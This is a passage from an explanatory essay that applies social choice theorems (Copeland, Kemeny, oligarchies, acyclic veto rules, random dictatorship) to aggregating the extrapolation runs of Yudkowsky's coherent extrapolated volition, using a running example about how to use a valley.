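If the five runs of the first profile were five people comparing responses x, y and w, the fitted model would score y above x, as the Borda count does. But developers often reduce the answers for each pair to a single majority label before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. In the first profile, x wins two votes, y one and w none, so x comes first. Using majority labels therefore reverses the order of x and y here, though it may look like a way to remove noise.

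The alternatives here are the responses the developers sampled, and language models often word the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard training isn't robust to such near-copies, so a few extra paraphrases of one answer can noticeably change the scores of other answers.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each candidate response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other candidate. Crowded responses therefore get less weight than isolated ones. They prove that with these weights, and a small penalty on large scores, adding a response almost identical to an existing one hardly changes the scores.

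The proof assumes that the share of people who prefer one response to another changes gradually as the responses change, so nearly identical responses must split people about evenly. That is reasonable for paraphrases, which people often choose between almost at random. The 33 farms violate this assumption because every run ranks them in the same order, based on slight differences in soil. The share that prefers the better farm is therefore 100%, however small the difference, which is why weighting the farms did not fully protect the valley.

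Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights also depend on how the developer measures the distance between responses. A designer who used this method for the valley would need a similar measure for plans, which would mean deciding whether an orchard is closer to a pasture or to a wood.

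## Accepting less than a complete ranking

The Borda count and the Kemeny rule rank or tie every pair of options, however badly the runs disagree. Arrow's definition of a rule requires a complete ranking, but CEV does not. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where extrapolated wishes agree and was willing to let it do nothing where they don't.

### Agreement in coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky calls agreement *coherence*. Wishes cohere when many people strongly share them and few strongly oppose them. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so this is not a majority vote. In his example, a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor one held by 60%. A wish also counts for more if it rests on a settled philosophy.

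In CEV, a person's wishes count for less if the extrapolation has a wide spread or if the wishes are *muddled*, meaning self-contradictory. For example, someone has a muddled wish if they would complain about not getting a banana but wouldn't want it once they had it. So CEV would not count each of Fred's runs as a vote alongside Ada's. If 52 of his 100 runs favor the farm and 48 the wild valley, Fred has hardly any view for the AI to count.

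The AI also needs less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Yudkowsky writes that it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He imagines an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons no one alive can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

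If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and he considers it a serious error to force an answer out of a procedure that has failed. He hoped for enough agreement to give civilization "emergency first aid" without deciding its whole future. For example, Fred might want the AI to put out a wildfire in the valley in every run, even if what he wants done with the land afterwards differs between runs.

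He changed his mind about part of this in the same essay. If the AI always needed broad agreement, people might never be able to replace the programmers' starting rules with much better ones. He therefore treated the rules about degrees of agreement as optional, and allowed them at the start only if they didn't demand "unrealistic unanimity".

### The unanimity relation

A designer who has only rankings cannot measure how strong a wish is. The simplest model of agreement, which we can call the *unanimity relation*, then ranks x above y if every run does and leaves the pair unranked if the runs disagree. This relation is transitive and satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship. It fails Arrow's requirements only because it is incomplete.

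In the base example, the relation ranks no pair. Run 2 prevents it from putting the wild valley (x) above the farm (y), Run 3 prevents it from putting the farm above the town (z), and Run 1 prevents it from putting the town above the wild valley. If we add the fenced valley (w), which every run ranks just below the wild valley, the relation puts x above w and leaves the other five pairs unranked.

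If a pair is ranked only when every run agrees on it, more runs leave more pairs unranked. Suppose again that each run has a 70% chance of ending in x, y, z and a 6% chance of ending in each of the other five rankings. A run puts x above y 82% of the time. All three of three runs do so 55% of the time, all of ten runs 14% of the time, and all of a hundred runs about once in 400 million. Under majority voting, extra runs make x, y, z more likely to be the result.

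### Oligarchies

A designer might look for a rule that decides more pairs than the unanimity relation without returning a full ranking. The philosopher Frederic Schick suggested relaxing Arrow's requirement by allowing ties that are not transitive. Gibbard showed in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014, written in 1969) that this leaves only what he called liberum veto oligarchies, after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block its business. Under such a rule, the members of one group, the oligarchy, prevail on any pair they agree about, and any pair they disagree about is tied.

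The proof uses field expansion, which still holds here. Let G be the smallest decisive set of runs. Suppose some but not all members of G rank x above y, and the combined result puts y above x. By IIA, we can move a third option, w, without changing how the combined result orders x and y.

| | Members of G that rank x above y | Other members of G | Runs outside G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | x | x and y, ordered as before | w |
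| Below | w, then y | w | x and y, ordered as before |

Every member of G ranks x above w, so the combined result does too. Since it puts y above x, it also puts y above w. The only runs that rank y above w are the other members of G, so they are almost decisive for this pair, and field expansion makes them decisive. They form a smaller set than G, which contradicts the choice of G. The combined result therefore can't put y above x if even one member of G ranks x above y.

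Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, instead kept full transitivity and allowed the rule to leave pairs unranked. The result is again an oligarchy, but a disagreement among its members now leaves the pair unranked rather than tied.

If the designer treats all runs alike, the oligarchy must contain every run. Weymark also proved that only one rule then remains under a slightly stronger Pareto condition, which ranks x above y if no run prefers y and at least one prefers x. This rule ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every run does, so it is the unanimity relation apart from its treatment of ties. A designer who wants a transitive result, keeps IIA and treats the runs alike is therefore limited to unanimity.

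An oligarchy of all the runs gives each run a veto over every comparison. If each of 100 runs has an independent 1% chance of a fault that reverses its ranking, there is a 63% chance that at least one run is faulty. A single faulty run is enough to block every comparison on which the others agree. A veto at least protects a person from being overridden, but a run's veto needs some other justification, such as extreme caution.

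A smaller oligarchy would leave fewer pairs undecided. For example, a designer could give vetoes to three detailed runs and ignore the rough ones wherever the three agree or conflict. Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible, with a dictator at one extreme and unanimity at the other.

These theorems also make it hard to build Yudkowsky's asymmetry into the combined result. Under unanimity, a single run can stop the AI from ranking "allow the town" above "prevent the town", but it can just as easily stop the opposite ranking, so any asymmetry has to come from what the AI does when two options are unranked.

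### Vetoes without full transitivity

A weaker requirement is that strict preferences be *acyclic*, meaning that they never form a loop. An acyclic result may put x above y and y above z while tying x with z. Acyclicity guarantees that, on any finite list, some option has no other option above it.

Suppose that a rule ranks one option above another only if at least 97 of 100 runs do, and otherwise ties them. If 97 runs rank x above y and 97 rank y above z, as few as 94 may rank x above z. In that case the rule ties x and z, so the result isn't transitive. The rule can't produce a cycle among three options, because each run can agree with at most two of the cycle's three comparisons, so average support for a comparison is at most two-thirds. In a cycle of k options the average is at most (k − 1)/k, which is below 97% for up to 33 options. Any four runs can together prevent the rule from ranking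 one option above another, but no single run can.

This protection weakens as the list grows. With 100 or more options, even a threshold of 99 runs permits a cycle, and only unanimity is safe. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, proved a more general result. Under any acyclic rule that meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA, if there are more alternatives than individuals, some individual can veto at least a critical number of pairs, which depends on how many alternatives and individuals there are. With a hundred runs, the theorem applies to an AI that compares a million plans but not to a designer who compares twenty. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extends the impossibility results to shorter lists by considering vetoes held by groups.

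Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a further result in 1972, which Ferejohn and Grether describe in *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977). If the output is acyclic for every profile, and the rule satisfies the Pareto condition, IIA and May's positive responsiveness, then some individual has a veto over every pair. The 97-run rule avoids this because it violates positive responsiveness. When support for the farm rises from 60 runs to 61, the farm and the wild valley remain tied, but positive responsiveness would require the extra run to break the tie.

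| What the output must satisfy | What the other conditions leave |
|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | A dictator |
| Complete, with transitive strict preferences | An oligarchy whose disagreements produce ties |
| Transitive but possibly incomplete | An oligarchy whose disagreements leave pairs unranked |
| Complete and acyclic, with positive responsiveness | An individual with a veto over every pair |

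The 97-run rule is the most attractive of these compromises for runs, because it tolerates up to three faulty runs. But its threshold is arbitrary, and it still leaves a pair undecided if the runs split 90 to 10.

### Choosing only a best option

An AI deciding how to use one valley needs to know the best use, but may not need to rank the others. If the list of options will never change, finding only the best option avoids the theorem. A rule could choose the option that beats every other by majority, and treat all options as equally acceptable if there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Arrow's original version of IIA, under which the choice from a list may depend only on how individuals rank the options on that list. Any rule satisfies this condition when the only list contains every option.

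The impossibility returns if the AI must also choose from other lists of options, for instance after a landslide rules out the town, and its choices across lists must meet two consistency conditions.

- *Contraction*: an option chosen from a list is still chosen when other options are removed.
- *Expansion*: if two options are both chosen from a short list, then a longer list that contains them cannot lead to the choice of one without the other.

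Suppose that x is chosen from {x, y} and y from {y, z}, possibly along with the other option. Something must be chosen from {x, y, z}. If it is z, then by contraction z is also chosen from {y, z}, where y is chosen too, so by expansion y is chosen from all three. If y is chosen from all three, the same reasoning applied to {x, y} shows that x is too. So x is chosen from all three in every case, and by contraction it is chosen from {x, z}. The choices from pairs are therefore transitive and form a complete ranking. If each choice from a pair also depends only on how the runs order that pair, and respects their unanimous preferences, Arrow's theorem applies and some run is a dictator.

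Contraction alone rules out majority voting on pairs. In the base example, choosing the wild valley from all three options would require choosing it over the town, but a majority prefers the town. The farm and the town also each lose to another option by majority, so no choice from all three satisfies contraction.

A designer could keep contraction and give up expansion by choosing every option that no other option beats unanimously. This rule also satisfies Plott's path independence, so choosing in stages doesn't affect the final set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, path independence requires only strict preferences to be transitive. For example, expansion fails if one run ranks the options wild valley, farm, town and another ranks them town, wild valley, farm. The rule accepts both the farm and the town when those are the only options. If the wild valley is also available, the rule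 keeps the town but drops the farm, because both runs prefer the wild valley to the farm.

That seems reasonable, so expansion may be too strong a condition. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, study rules that combine individuals' choices from every list instead of their rankings, and find that the impossibility depends crucially on which consistency conditions the choices must meet. The drawback of giving up expansion is that the AI may have many acceptable options left. In the base example, all three options remain.

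### Following a run drawn at random

Another way to settle a disagreement is a lottery. Under *random dictatorship*, the designer draws one run and follows its ranking. In the base example, if each run has an equal chance, the wild valley beats the farm with probability 2/3, the farm beats the town with probability 2/3, and the town beats the wild valley with probability 2/3. These probabilities form a cycle, but any ranking the designer draws is transitive.

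The designer must draw once and keep the result. If the AI drew separately for each pair, the probability of a cycle would be (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one-third.

*Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules* (Peleg and Pattanaik, 1986) proved that any lottery meeting conditions like Arrow's must be close to a random dictatorship. The paper studies rules that give each available option a probability of being chosen, for every list of options and every profile, and imposes three conditions on them.

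- A counterpart of IIA makes the probabilities for a list depend only on how individuals rank the options on it.
- *Ex-post Pareto optimality* means that the lottery never picks an option if everyone prefers another available one.
- *Regularity* means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already available.

Under these conditions, power is distributed almost completely as in a weighted random dictatorship, in which each individual has a fixed chance of deciding. Sprumont (2025), in *Theoretical Economics*, credits Andrew McLennan with a related 1980 result that independence and unanimity are essentially enough to characterize random dictatorship.

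Regularity excludes some natural alternatives. For example, a designer might follow the majority when there are two options and pick one at random when three options form a cycle. Under this rule, the farm in the base example has no chance against the wild valley alone, but a one-third chance once the town is added. Under random dictatorship, its chance is one-third in both cases.

Sprumont considers rules that use only, for each pair of options, the share of individuals who prefer one to the other. Every pair is split evenly if half the runs end in the ranking x, y, z and half in z, y, x, and also if all six rankings are equally common. A rule that uses only these shares must therefore treat the two cases alike, but random dictatorship never chooses y, the farm, in the first case and chooses it one time in three in the second.

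A lottery among people can be fair. If Ada, Ben and Cleo have equal claims on the valley and it can have only one use, giving each an equal chance to choose that use respects their claims, though one person's values would still decide everything. A lottery over all of humanity would also carry a small chance of letting someone with horrifying values decide the future.

Drawing one of Fred's runs by lottery adds nothing if the runs differ only by chance. Each run is already a random draw from what the procedure could produce, so picking one of a hundred gives exactly the same odds as making a single run. It also wastes the other ninety-nine, which a majority vote could use to cancel independent errors. The lottery is openly arbitrary, like Yudkowsky's dice, but it makes more sense as a last resort, when the runs have reached different endpoints that are all acceptable and the AI still has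 to pick one.

### Acting on an incomplete ranking

An AI has to do something even when the runs together rank no pair, so the designer must choose a default. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable. For the valley, this favors leaving the land wild, the option that is easiest to undo. In the base example, the AI would therefore act as if x had won, even though only one run ranks x first.

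If builders are about to start on the town, an AI that does nothing lets them go ahead, and it would have to intervene to keep the valley wild. The designer has to decide whether the default is whatever happens without the AI or whatever keeps the most options open. Each run can block a departure from the default, so this decision may matter more than anything in the rankings.

Waiting may also help the runs agree, if the AI uses the time to extrapolate further or learn more about the valley. But waiting can lead to an outcome that every run rejects. Suppose the owner will sell the valley to a mining company at the end of the year unless the AI has settled on one of the three uses, and all three runs rank the mine last. The unanimity relation then rules out the default, but the AI needs a second rule for choosing among the wild valley, the farm and the town. It could use a lottery or the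 Kemeny rule, though the Kemeny rule would still need a tie-breaker in the base example.

An incomplete ranking can also lead an AI through a series of choices to an outcome that every run ranks below its starting point. In the base example with the fenced valley (w) added, the unanimity relation doesn't rank the town against either version of the wild valley. If the AI accepts any exchange that isn't unanimously worse, it may trade the unfenced valley for a plan to build the town, then trade that plan for the fenced valley. Each exchange is permissible, but every run ranks the unfenced valley above the fenced one.

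The designer could have the AI remember the options it has given up and refuse anything that every run ranks below one of them. It would then refuse the fenced valley after giving up the unfenced one. But two AIs with the same runs and the same options might act differently because they had given up different options in the past.

Alternatively, the AI could move only to options that every run prefers to the AI's current one. No run would rank such a move as a loss, but the AI could miss gains. Suppose it considers a farm in this valley, worth 4 to Run 1 and −1 to Run 2, and then a nature reserve in the next valley, worth −1 to Run 1 and 4 to Run 2. If it considers them one at a time, it rejects both, because each is a loss to one run. Together they are worth 3 to each run. The AI can find such gains by comparing whole packages of decisions, although the number of packages grows quickly with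 the number of decisions.
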